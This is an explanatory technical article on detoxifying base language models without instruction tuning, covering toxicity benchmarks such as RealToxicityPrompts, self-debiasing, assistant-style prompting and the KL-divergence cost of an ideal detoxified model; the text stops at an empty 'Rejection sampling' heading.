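# Detoxifying base language models without instruction tuning: how much fluency, topic and capability it costs

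## What is a base model, and what does it mean to detoxify one?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Most of its training text comes from the web, which contains insults and threats as well as recipes and news, so the model will continue an abusive passage as readily as a polite one. Detoxifying the model means making abusive output less likely while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Commercial developers mostly do this while turning the base model into an assistant. Other methods change the model's output probabilities, internal activations, weights or training data, but leave it a model that continues text.

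### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

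$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$p_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

At $T=1$ these are the model's own probabilities. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T=0.5$ they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $T=0.1$ the top token's probability rises to about 0.999. Many experiments also use nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. At a setting of 0.9, the program draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Temperature and nucleus sampling both affect how toxic a model looks. A slur that is much less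 likely than the top token will appear occasionally at temperature 1 and almost never at 0.1.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning is later training on requests paired with good answers. Further training on people's preferences between answers usually follows, and the term here covers both. Given the invented prompt "Write a note to the neighbour who keeps blocking my driveway," an instruction-tuned model would write the note, very likely a courteous one. A base model would treat the sentence as the opening of a document and continue with text that tends to follow such a sentence. That could be the next line of a writing exercise ("Write a note to your landlord about the heating") or a forum reply advising the writer to tell the selfish moron that the tow truck is on its way. The rude reply is a reasonable prediction, because people do post such replies to such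 complaints.

The boundary between base and instruction-tuned models has blurred. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that nobody can rule out other models' output in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, an open model with 400 billion parameters released in January 2026, comes in chat-ready, "Base" and "TrueBase" versions. TrueBase is a snapshot from earlier in the same training run, after 10 trillion tokens and before any instruction data. Arcee sees a market for this distinction, which suggests that many models labeled "base" were trained on some instructions and answers.

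Few members of the public encounter a base model in 2026, and the companies with the most capable systems do not release theirs. The main users are researchers, and developers who want to do their own tuning. The research institute Ai2 releases base models for both groups. Its *Olmo 3*, an open-weight family from November 2025, has base versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters alongside Instruct and Think versions. Ai2 offers the base versions as a starting point for further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A year later, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* added five small base models for people with modest hardware and compared them with 37 other open base models.

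Some people want a base model for the text it produces. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models picked 7 disproportionately often, while the base model's choices were much closer to evenly spread. In a small contest, human judges also rated the base model's poems the most original, though they found the tuned models' poems more pleasant.

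Base models are also used to simulate people. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their tuned counterparts answer 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey in the role of individual respondents. The base models' answers matched the real spread of opinion better in every comparison. When asked to estimate the percentages directly, the tuned models generally did better. In *SimBench* (2025), base models tended to be more accurate on questions where people disagree, and tuned models on questions where they agree.

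For users like these, instruction tuning is a poor way to reduce toxicity, because it removes some of what they wanted from a base model. But toxicity is still a problem for them. In the model card for the smaller Olmo 3 base model, Ai2 warns that users can easily prompt such models to produce harmful content, and that the models may also produce it when nobody intended it.

### What counts as toxic

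In practice, detoxification researchers count text as toxic if a toxicity classifier gives it a high score. They most often use Perspective API, a free service built to help websites moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that people would probably leave the conversation. The service also scores insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and other categories separately, but detoxification papers mostly report the general toxicity score. Detoxify is an open-source toxicity classifier that researchers can run on their own machines.

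A classifier of this kind is a function $h$ that maps a text $y$ to a number $h(y)$ between 0 and 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) explains that Perspective's developers calibrated its scores as probabilities, so a text that scores 0.5 is as likely to be toxic as not. A score of 0.9 therefore means that a comment is very likely toxic, not that it is severely toxic, and an obvious but mild insult may score higher than a veiled threat. Classifiers also make systematic mistakes, such as overrating the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention minorities.

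Researchers use "detoxification" for two tasks. The first is rewriting, in which a program turns a rude sentence into a civil one with the same meaning, so that "this idiot deleted my file" becomes "this person deleted my file". A judge can compare the two sentences to check whether the meaning survived. The second is detoxifying a generator, which means changing the probability distribution over everything the model might write after any prompt, so there is no original sentence to compare with. Success means that toxic continuations become rarer across many random draws, including after toxic prompts, while the other continuations stay about as likely relative to each other.

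### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues built the standard test of this in 2020 from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Only about 2% of the documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, so a random sample would have contained little toxic text. The team instead scored individual sentences with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each of these 100,000 sentences in half, used the opening half as the prompt (about 12 tokens long on average), and scored the two halves separately. After some filtering, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic.

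To test a model, the team had it write 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. Two summary numbers come out of this, and the field still uses both. Let $y_{j,k}$ be continuation $k$ of prompt $j$, with $N$ prompts and $K$ continuations of each. Expected maximum toxicity is the worst score for each prompt, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{1\le k\le K}h(y_{j,k})$$

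Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches 0.5:

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{1\le k\le K}h(y_{j,k})\ge 0.5\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Gehman and colleagues ran five set-ups: three generations of OpenAI's GPT models and a model called CTRL in two modes.

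| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web mode | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

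The surprising results are in the non-toxic columns. Each of these models wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries for roughly half of the innocuous prompts. The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-2 are nearly the same, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the version of GPT-2 in the test had 124 million.

The model in the bottom row is the ordinary CTRL model, whose training data included web text and books as well as Wikipedia, although the paper loosely describes it as trained on just Wikipedia. CTRL's developers put a label in front of each training document to mark its source, and Gehman and colleagues used the Wikipedia label when generating text. With no prompt, the label made the output clearly less toxic than that of the other models, but most of that benefit disappeared when the model was given half a sentence from the web to continue. This is evidence that a prompt can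 override a request for encyclopedic style, but it provides little evidence about how a model trained only on Wikipedia would behave.

"Half of innocuous prompts" also sounds worse than it is, for two reasons. First, each prompt gets 25 tries, so even a rare toxic continuation is likely to turn up eventually. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance of only 2.7% would produce a toxicity probability of 0.5. Prompts differ, so the real share of toxic continuations must be somewhat higher. Second, many of the innocuous prompts come from toxic sentences. Half of the 100,000 sentences were toxic by design, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts were, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts are the clean first halves of toxic sentences. A good predictor of web text should give some probability to the way those sentences really ended. But the models also produced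 toxic text without a prompt. Given only a start-of-text marker, all five produced something that scored above 0.5 within 100 attempts, on average.

Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led every unmodified model to produce at least one continuation with a score of 0.9. A "challenging" subset of this kind, now with 1,199 prompts, has become a common test. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses it on base versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It samples three continuations per prompt at temperature 0.1, whereas Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 at temperature 1. Scores from the two set-ups are not comparable, because taking fewer samples makes it less likely that a highly toxic continuation will appear.

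### Measuring what else changed

A model that answered every prompt with a row of full stops would have a toxicity near zero. Researchers therefore need some measure of whether the text is still any good, and the usual ones come from the training objective itself. The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Cross-entropy loss is the average surprise over a text of $n$ tokens, in units called nats, and perplexity is its exponential:

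$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

Given the prompt "We sent it back because", a model might continue with the four tokens "the soup was cold", giving "the" a probability of 1/2, "soup" 1/16, "was" 1/2 and "cold" 1/4. The surprises are 0.693, 2.773, 0.693 and 1.386 nats. They total 5.545 and average 1.386, so the perplexity is $e^{1.386}=4$. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If a detoxification method lowers the probability of "cold" from 1/4 to 1/64 and leaves the other three unchanged, the perplexity of this harmless continuation doubles to 8.

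Papers use perplexity in two ways. Some measure how well the detoxified model predicts real text that people wrote. Gehman and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 18 for the original GPT-2 on held-out web text. Base models in general are still evaluated this way. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), for instance, uses newly published text to reduce the risk that a model has already seen it. Other papers take text that the detoxified model wrote and compute its perplexity under a second, larger model, assuming that fluent text is predictable. This is the usual measure of fluency, but it is crude because dull repetition is predictable too. Saglam and Kalogerias report a perplexity of only 4.13 for a larger GPT-2 because text sampled at temperature 0.1 is already very predictable.

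In their results, that model had an average maximum toxicity of 0.591 on the challenging prompts before any modification. They then applied RAD, a decoding method that uses a separate scoring model to favour less toxic tokens, at three increasing strengths. Toxicity fell to 0.209, then 0.159, then 0.134, while perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.50, then 6.25, then 7.21. The last step reduced toxicity only slightly but raised perplexity by almost a full point. The harder a method pushes a base model away from toxic text, the more it tends to damage the rest of what the model writes.

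## Why is a base model harder to make safe than an instruction-tuned one?

A base model could be harder to make safe because it starts out more toxic than an instruction-tuned one, or because it responds less to correction. Comparisons of small open models support the first explanation well. The second is true of a plain request to be polite, but base models respond much better to some other kinds of guidance, including kinds that need only a prompt.

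### How a base model follows its prompt into abuse

A base model gives insults a high probability after a football forum prompt such as "The referee was a disgrace, and whoever hired him is" (an invented example), and a much lower probability after the opening of a sober match report. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, read a sample of highly toxic output from seven open models and found that the continuation usually contained the same kind of abuse as the prompt.

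Models seem to follow the tone of a prompt more closely than the original writers did. Gehman and colleagues found that in the sentences behind RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity of the first half had a slight negative correlation (−0.08) with that of the second. This is probably due in part to how they chose the sentences, since one toxic half is enough to give a whole sentence a high score. But all the models they tested were clearly more toxic after toxic prompts.

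A base model also has no assistant role in which refusing is normal. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write one side of a conversation, where "I can't help with that" is an ordinary reply. A base model continuing a complaint from a football forum gives a refusal almost no probability, because people writing such posts don't stop halfway to say they can't finish.

Asking for politeness does not create such a role, because the request is more text to continue. If "Please be polite" stands above the complaint, the model predicts what usually follows those words on the web, which could well be a heated thread that needed a moderator. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, illustrate the problem with the phrase "The following text is not racist". A reader would expect the text that follows to be something somebody might take for racist, because people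 don't usually say this about plainly harmless text. Language models of that time were also bad at handling negation.

Finally, an assistant can avoid toxicity by declining, and a toxicity classifier will give the refusal a low score. When Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) tried prompts of this kind on ChatGPT in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, it persistently refused to continue them. A detoxified base model has to produce harmless words that also fit the grammar and the subject. For the referee prompt, "paid far too much" would work. Other prompts have almost no harmless continuation that fits. One in RealToxicityPrompts breaks off in the middle of a threat quoted in a police report, and the method Schick and colleagues tested left GPT-2's death threat unchanged.

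### Base models start out more toxic

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared four small base models with the versions that Meta and Google had instruction-tuned. They used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from the same source with high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 about race, age, gender or religion. Each model continued each prompt once, for up to 50 tokens, at temperature 0, so it always chose the most likely token. A hate-speech classifier scored the continuations, and any score above 0.5 counted as toxic.

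The team then trained the instruction-tuned models a little further on Dolly, a Databricks dataset of about 15,000 instructions and answers that contains no deliberately toxic material. They made one pass through the data using LoRA, a low-compute technique that trains a small number of added weights.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Tuned version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
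| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Instruction tuning lowered the overall rate of toxic continuations in every pair of models. For Gemma-2-2B, the number fell from about 158 to 14. The percentages are low throughout, partly because this classifier detects abuse of particular groups rather than rudeness in general, and partly because each model generates only one continuation per prompt. Although the overall rates fell, Llama-2-7B's rate on the 100 prompts about gender rose from 7% to 15% after tuning.

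As the last column shows, a short round of training on harmless data undid most of the improvement in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and left Gemma-2B more toxic than its base version. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training or picked up patterns from the new data. Forgetting should move each model's toxicity back towards that of its base version, while picking up new patterns should bring different models to similar rates. The figures do not fit the first explanation neatly, because Llama-2-7B had the most toxic base version of the four and ended up the least toxic, while Gemma-2B went from least toxic to most. Four models are too few to settle this, but the ease of the reversal fits separate evidence that preference training bypasses the components that produce toxic text without removing them.

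In a more recent comparison, Zhang and colleagues used toxic and non-toxic prompts from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a collection of safety tests that draws on RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the output with Perspective.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% |
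| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% |

The paper's figures are probably toxicity probabilities in the usual sense, although it loosely defines the metric as an average toxicity score expressed as a percentage. The Llama base model's figure of 0.9875 can hardly be an average score, because the same results give the model an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84 on toxic prompts, and an average score cannot be higher than the average of the maximum scores.

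If so, instruction tuning helped much more with clean prompts, where Llama's figure fell by about seven-eighths, than with toxic ones, where it fell by only about a third. Some of the drop on toxic prompts may come from refusals rather than better continuations. One output that Zhang and colleagues print finishes an insult and then adds, "I can't engage with that kind of language."

Instruction-tuned models still produce toxic text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four of them on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, and found toxic output on 34% to 40% of prompts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest rate, at 39.5%.

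### Base models respond badly to polite requests

The best-controlled test of whether base models respond less to correction comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of the same model. When the prompt included an instruction to be safe and respectful, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. Without the instruction, this advantage disappeared. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3. Human raters confirmed the first two results.

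Model size cannot explain this, because OpenAI compared models of the same size. Tuning had mostly made the models more obedient, to harmful instructions as well as helpful ones. For that generation, the evidence supports the claim that tuned models are easier to correct, but goes against the claim that they start out less toxic. Later tuned models were also less toxic by default. *DecodingTrust* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a toxicity probability of around 1% on non-toxic prompts when told simply to complete a text, although a hostile system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) could still make their output toxic.

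Morabito and colleagues tested a politeness request on GPT-2 Large, a base model with 774 million parameters, and text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model from the GPT-3 family. They put the words "Be positive, polite, respectful, compliant or loveable, modest, helpful, and kind for:" before each of about 1,200 challenging prompts. As controls, they used a rude version of this preamble and a version with random characters. The figures are the percentage of continuations that Perspective classified as toxic.

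| Preamble | GPT-2 Large | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 31.2% |
| Polite | 64.1% | 19.8% |
| Rude | 73.2% | 81.8% |
| Random characters | 56.0% | 35.7% |

The polite preamble made GPT-2 Large more toxic. The rude one made it more toxic still, but the gap between the two was only 9 percentage points, compared with 62 for text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 is also far larger than GPT-2 Large, so this experiment cannot show how much of the difference between the models comes from tuning. In another experiment with a small base model, a politeness prompt barely changed the toxicity score, which was 31.0 with the prompt and 31.15 without it.

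Newer work of this kind mostly concerns models that already follow instructions. For example, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones on toxic RealToxicityPrompts openings, using neutral, hostile and "non-toxic" system prompts. Similar tests on the continuations of current base models are hard to find.

### Self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues' self-debiasing method uses a base model's suggestibility to reduce toxicity, without training or a separate classifier. It runs the model twice at each step, once on the ordinary prompt and once with a sentence in front that invites abusive text, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language:". If a word becomes more likely with this sentence in place, the method lowers its probability in the ordinary run.

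Let $p(w\mid x)$ be the probability of word $w$ after prompt $x$, and $p(w\mid x^{+})$ its probability when the inviting sentence comes first. The method computes the difference and then a new distribution $\tilde p$:

$$\Delta(w)=p(w\mid x)-p(w\mid x^{+}),\qquad \tilde p(w\mid x)\propto \alpha(w)\,p(w\mid x)$$

$$\alpha(w)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\Delta(w)\ge 0\\ e^{\lambda\Delta(w)} & \text{if }\Delta(w)<0\end{cases}$$

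The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method suppresses suspect words. Suppose that "idiot" has a probability of 0.20 after the prompt and 0.35 after the inviting sentence and the prompt. The difference is −0.15, so at $\lambda=10$ the method multiplies the original 0.20 by $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. If all other words keep their weight, rescaling the total to 1 gives "idiot" a probability of about 0.05. Words that are not suspect keep the same probabilities relative to each other, as they should in harmless text.

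The method depends on the difference between the two probabilities rather than their ratio, so it is weak against rare words. If a slur's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004, the slur has become four times as likely, but the difference is only −0.003. The method then lowers its probability by 3% at $\lambda=10$ and by about a quarter at $\lambda=100$. This matters little when decoding searches for the most likely text, as in the 2021 experiments, but it would matter more with random sampling at temperature 1.

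Schick and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used 1,225 challenging prompts and applied six inviting sentences at once, one for each kind of abuse. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Setting | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT2-XL | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=10$ | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=50$ | 34.7% | 19.2 |
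| Self-debiasing, $\lambda=100$ | 29.5% | 21.4 |

For 100 of the prompts, human raters judged the ordinary output and the output at the strongest setting. The share they called toxic fell from 39.0% to 19.7%. The share they called coherent and consistent with the topic rose slightly, from 86.3% to 91.0%, as did fluency. The higher perplexity reflects a change in the model's predictions, because the method often penalises harmless words too, but readers did not notice any damage in these short continuations. Generation is also slower, because each kind of abuse needs its own extra run.

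Describing abuse to a base model does help it avoid toxic text, but toxicity scores alone overstate how well it understands the descriptions. Morabito and colleagues tested self-debiasing on GPT-2 Large at $\lambda=100$, where it cut toxic continuations from 51.9% to 24.4%. When they replaced the descriptions of abuse with descriptions of polite text, which should have increased toxicity, the figure still fell to 31.7%. With random letters it fell to 37.9%, about half of the full reduction. This may be because the method penalises a word if any of the six added sentences makes it more likely. After prompts like these the most likely words are often toxic, so almost any change to the prompt will lower the probability of some of them.

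### Giving a base model an assistant to imitate

A base model is unlikely to refuse in the middle of a forum post, but much more likely to refuse if the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests, with labels marking the user's and assistant's turns. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat-tuned versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

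Two of the three base models were recent enough that their training data could have included ChatGPT's refusals, and it may also have included instructions and answers. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests, though often bluntly and briefly or by claiming not to understand. These rates are rough, because the researchers counted refusals by their opening phrases and small changes to a prompt can alter the rates a lot. Even so, base models seem to learn from ordinary text that assistants sometimes refuse requests.

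*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) makes fuller use of this with a fixed prompt called URIAL. The prompt starts by describing a helpful, polite and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with carefully written answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. One question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The answer in the prompt expresses sympathy, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something constructive. A new request is added at the end, and the base model continues the pattern.

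ChatGPT rated the safety of replies to 200 harmful or provocative requests from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with a bare question-and-answer template and 1.97 with ordinary examples in a plain style. URIAL raised this to 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight, close to the 5.00 of Meta's chat-tuned version. Mistral-7B scored higher with URIAL (4.92) than its own instruction-tuned version did (4.75). The examples did not have to deal with anything harmful. For the larger Llama-2-70B, the description of the assistant plus a single answer about renewable energy raised the score from 1.50 to 4.88. Going from three examples to eight made Llama-2-7B safer but slightly lowered its ratings on all the other measures, with helpfulness falling from 4.22 to 4.08.

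The paper also helps explain why prompting can be so effective. It examined how base models ranked each token in answers from their tuned counterparts. In the Llama-2-7B pair, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The differences were concentrated near the start of the answer, in words such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) cites similar evidence that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens. If a prompt makes the right opening likely, a base model can often produce the rest of the answer.

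These results show that base models can sometimes respond to correction. They do so when the context makes polite text the natural continuation, and a bare request for politeness often fails to create that context. But URIAL solves a different problem from detoxifying continuations. It was tested on requests to an assistant, not half-finished insults, and it works by making the base model write like an assistant. Someone who wants realistic forum posts or simulated survey answers would lose much of the realism they need, as they would with instruction tuning.

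## Why should suppressing toxic text cost any fluency?

In principle, suppressing toxic text should cost very little fluency. For most prompts, a base model assigns plenty of probability to harmless continuations. If a method removed the toxic ones and shared their probability among the rest, the remaining text would be as fluent as before. Researchers can calculate the smallest change that achieves this and judge real methods against it.

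### The ideal detoxified model

Take a single prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the base model writes continuation $y$. Count a continuation as non-toxic if its classifier score $h(y)$ is below 0.5, and let $a$ be the total probability of all the non-toxic ones. The ideal model is then

$$p^*(y)=\begin{cases}p(y)/a & \text{if } h(y)<0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) study filtered models of this kind and stress that filtering preserves the relative probabilities of any two permitted texts. If the base model makes "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times as likely as the same sentence with "Africa", the filtered model does too.

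The KL divergence of the ideal from the base model is the average of $\ln(p^*(y)/p(y))$ over text that the ideal model writes. That ratio is $1/a$ for every permitted text, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\ln\frac{1}{a}=-\ln a$$

Kim and colleagues show that $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)-\ln a$ for any model $q$ that avoids toxic text completely, where $p$ is the base model, $p^*$ is $p$ conditioned on non-toxic text, and $a$ is the probability that $p$ produces non-toxic text. Because a KL divergence is never negative, $q$ must diverge from $p$ by at least $-\ln a$. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains that the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so dividing by the length gives a fair average per token.

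| Non-toxic share $a$ | KL divergence, 20-token continuation | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 nats | 0.003 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0.03 nats |
| 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 0.23 nats |

The top row is a reasonable guess for an ordinary prompt, based on GPT-2's results on innocuous ones. The middle row is closer to the challenging prompts, and the bottom row is an extreme case, such as a half-finished threat. The necessary change is therefore tiny on most prompts and large only on the worst.

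The ideal model also predicts non-toxic text slightly better than the base model does. It divides the probability of every non-toxic continuation by $a$, which is less than 1, so its total loss on each one falls by $-\ln a$. Its loss on toxic text is infinite. If a detoxified model's loss on non-toxic text rises, the cause must be the method or the classifier, because removing only the toxic text would lower that loss.

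In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that filtering toxic documents out of the training data raised a model's loss even on nontoxic text. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents above a chosen Perspective toxicity score. With a cutoff of 0.2, the loss on test documents scoring below 0.1 rose from 2.30 to 2.33 nats per token, although the filter would have kept all of those documents. With a cutoff of 0.05, the loss rose to 2.47. That filter removed 78% of the training documents and would also have rejected some of the test documents, so the larger rise could come from the smaller training set, the exclusion of text like those test documents, or both.

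### KL divergence and perplexity measure different things

An average divergence of 0.23 nats per token does not mean that the perplexity of the generated text rises by 26% ($e^{0.23}\approx1.26$). If the base model $p$ scores text from a modified model $q$, the average surprise over a whole continuation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\ln p(y)]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, a measure of how varied its text is. A method can therefore reduce perplexity by making the output monotonous. Suppose that a modified model always writes the same 20 tokens, and that the base model gives each of them a probability of 1/2. The perplexity is 2, which looks superb, but the KL divergence is $20\ln 2$, or 13.9 nats. That is three times the cost of the ideal model on the worst prompt in the table.

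Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, used DPO, a preference-training technique, to train GPT-2 Large to prefer non-toxic continuations. The perplexity of its output fell from 25.6 to 21.6, which would normally count as an improvement in fluency. But the entropy of its continuations also fell, from 52.1 to 39.5, and it repeated itself more. An ideally detoxified model could have higher or lower perplexity than the original, depending on whether the harmless continuations are less or more predictable than the toxic ones they replace.

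### The exact next-token rule

A language model writes one token at a time, so the ideal has to become a rule for choosing the next token. Let $g(s)$ be the chance that the text ends up non-toxic if the base model carries on from the partial text $s$. Bayes' rule gives the ideal probability of the next token $v$:

$$p^*(v\mid s)=p(v\mid s)\,\frac{g(sv)}{g(s)}$$

The rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance of a non-toxic ending after that token, divided by the chance before it. In an invented example, only three tokens can follow the prompt "The referee was a disgrace, and whoever hired him is". The chance of a non-toxic ending before the next token is the weighted average of the chances after each of the three, which is 0.3 in this example.

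| Next token | Base probability | Chance of a non-toxic ending | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| an | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| paid | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.53 |

The rule makes the harmless word "an" much less likely because "idiot" tends to follow it. The rule changes nothing where every candidate token has the same chance of a non-toxic ending. Even on a toxic prompt, most of the change may fall on a few tokens. Over a complete non-toxic continuation, the fractions multiply to $1/a$.

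Blocking bad words gives a different result because it acts too late. A filter that only blocked "idiot" would leave "an" at a probability of 0.5, and the model would then need another word to follow it. Kim and colleagues consider banning the word "malaria". The ideal model would make an opening such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, whereas a word filter lets the model write the opening and then removes its natural ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), which is about forcing models to follow a grammar, proves that blocking matches the ideal at a given step only if every permitted token has the same chance of an acceptable ending. In the referee example, blocking is 0.35 nats away from the ideal at the first step alone.

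$g$ is difficult to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token continuations, and an exact answer would require a classifier score for each. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* that no shortcut is known when the classifier is a neural network, because its score for a partial text cannot simply be updated as each token arrives. Kim and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption in computer science (P ≠ NP), that no ordinary language model can reproduce the ideal in every case. Their proof relies on text that encodes hard logic puzzles, so we can infer little from it about how closely a model could approximate the ideal for toxicity.

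### A softer target

Many methods aim for a distribution with no sharp cutoff, in which a text loses more probability the higher its toxicity score:

$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z_\beta}\,p(y)\,e^{-\beta h(y)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength, and $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution, known as an exponential tilt, is also the target of a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's output and adjusts the weights to make well-scored text more likely. To keep the model close to its original behaviour, developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence. For toxicity, training then tries to minimise

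$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[h(y)]+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)-\ln Z_\beta\Big)$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $q$ equals $p_\beta$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use this result to explain why the penalty matters. Without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on whichever text scores best, which for toxicity could be a row of full stops. They also distinguish between choosing the wrong target and approximating the right one badly.

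Unlike the sharp cutoff, the tilt shifts probability among harmless sentences according to their classifier scores. At $\beta=5$, a harmless sentence that scores 0.3 loses 63% of its probability relative to one that scores 0.1. Even a perfect implementation can therefore raise the loss on some non-toxic text, especially sentences whose toxicity the classifier tends to overrate.

Training may also reduce toxicity much less than intended. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the model writes it, so toxic text is corrected less often as it becomes rarer. In a toy experiment, they trained a small version of GPT-2 to continue "This man is a" with two tokens. The probability of swear words fell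 quickly at first and then barely changed. Developers can penalise the worst outputs more heavily, but this usually makes the average output worse.

### Rejection sampling

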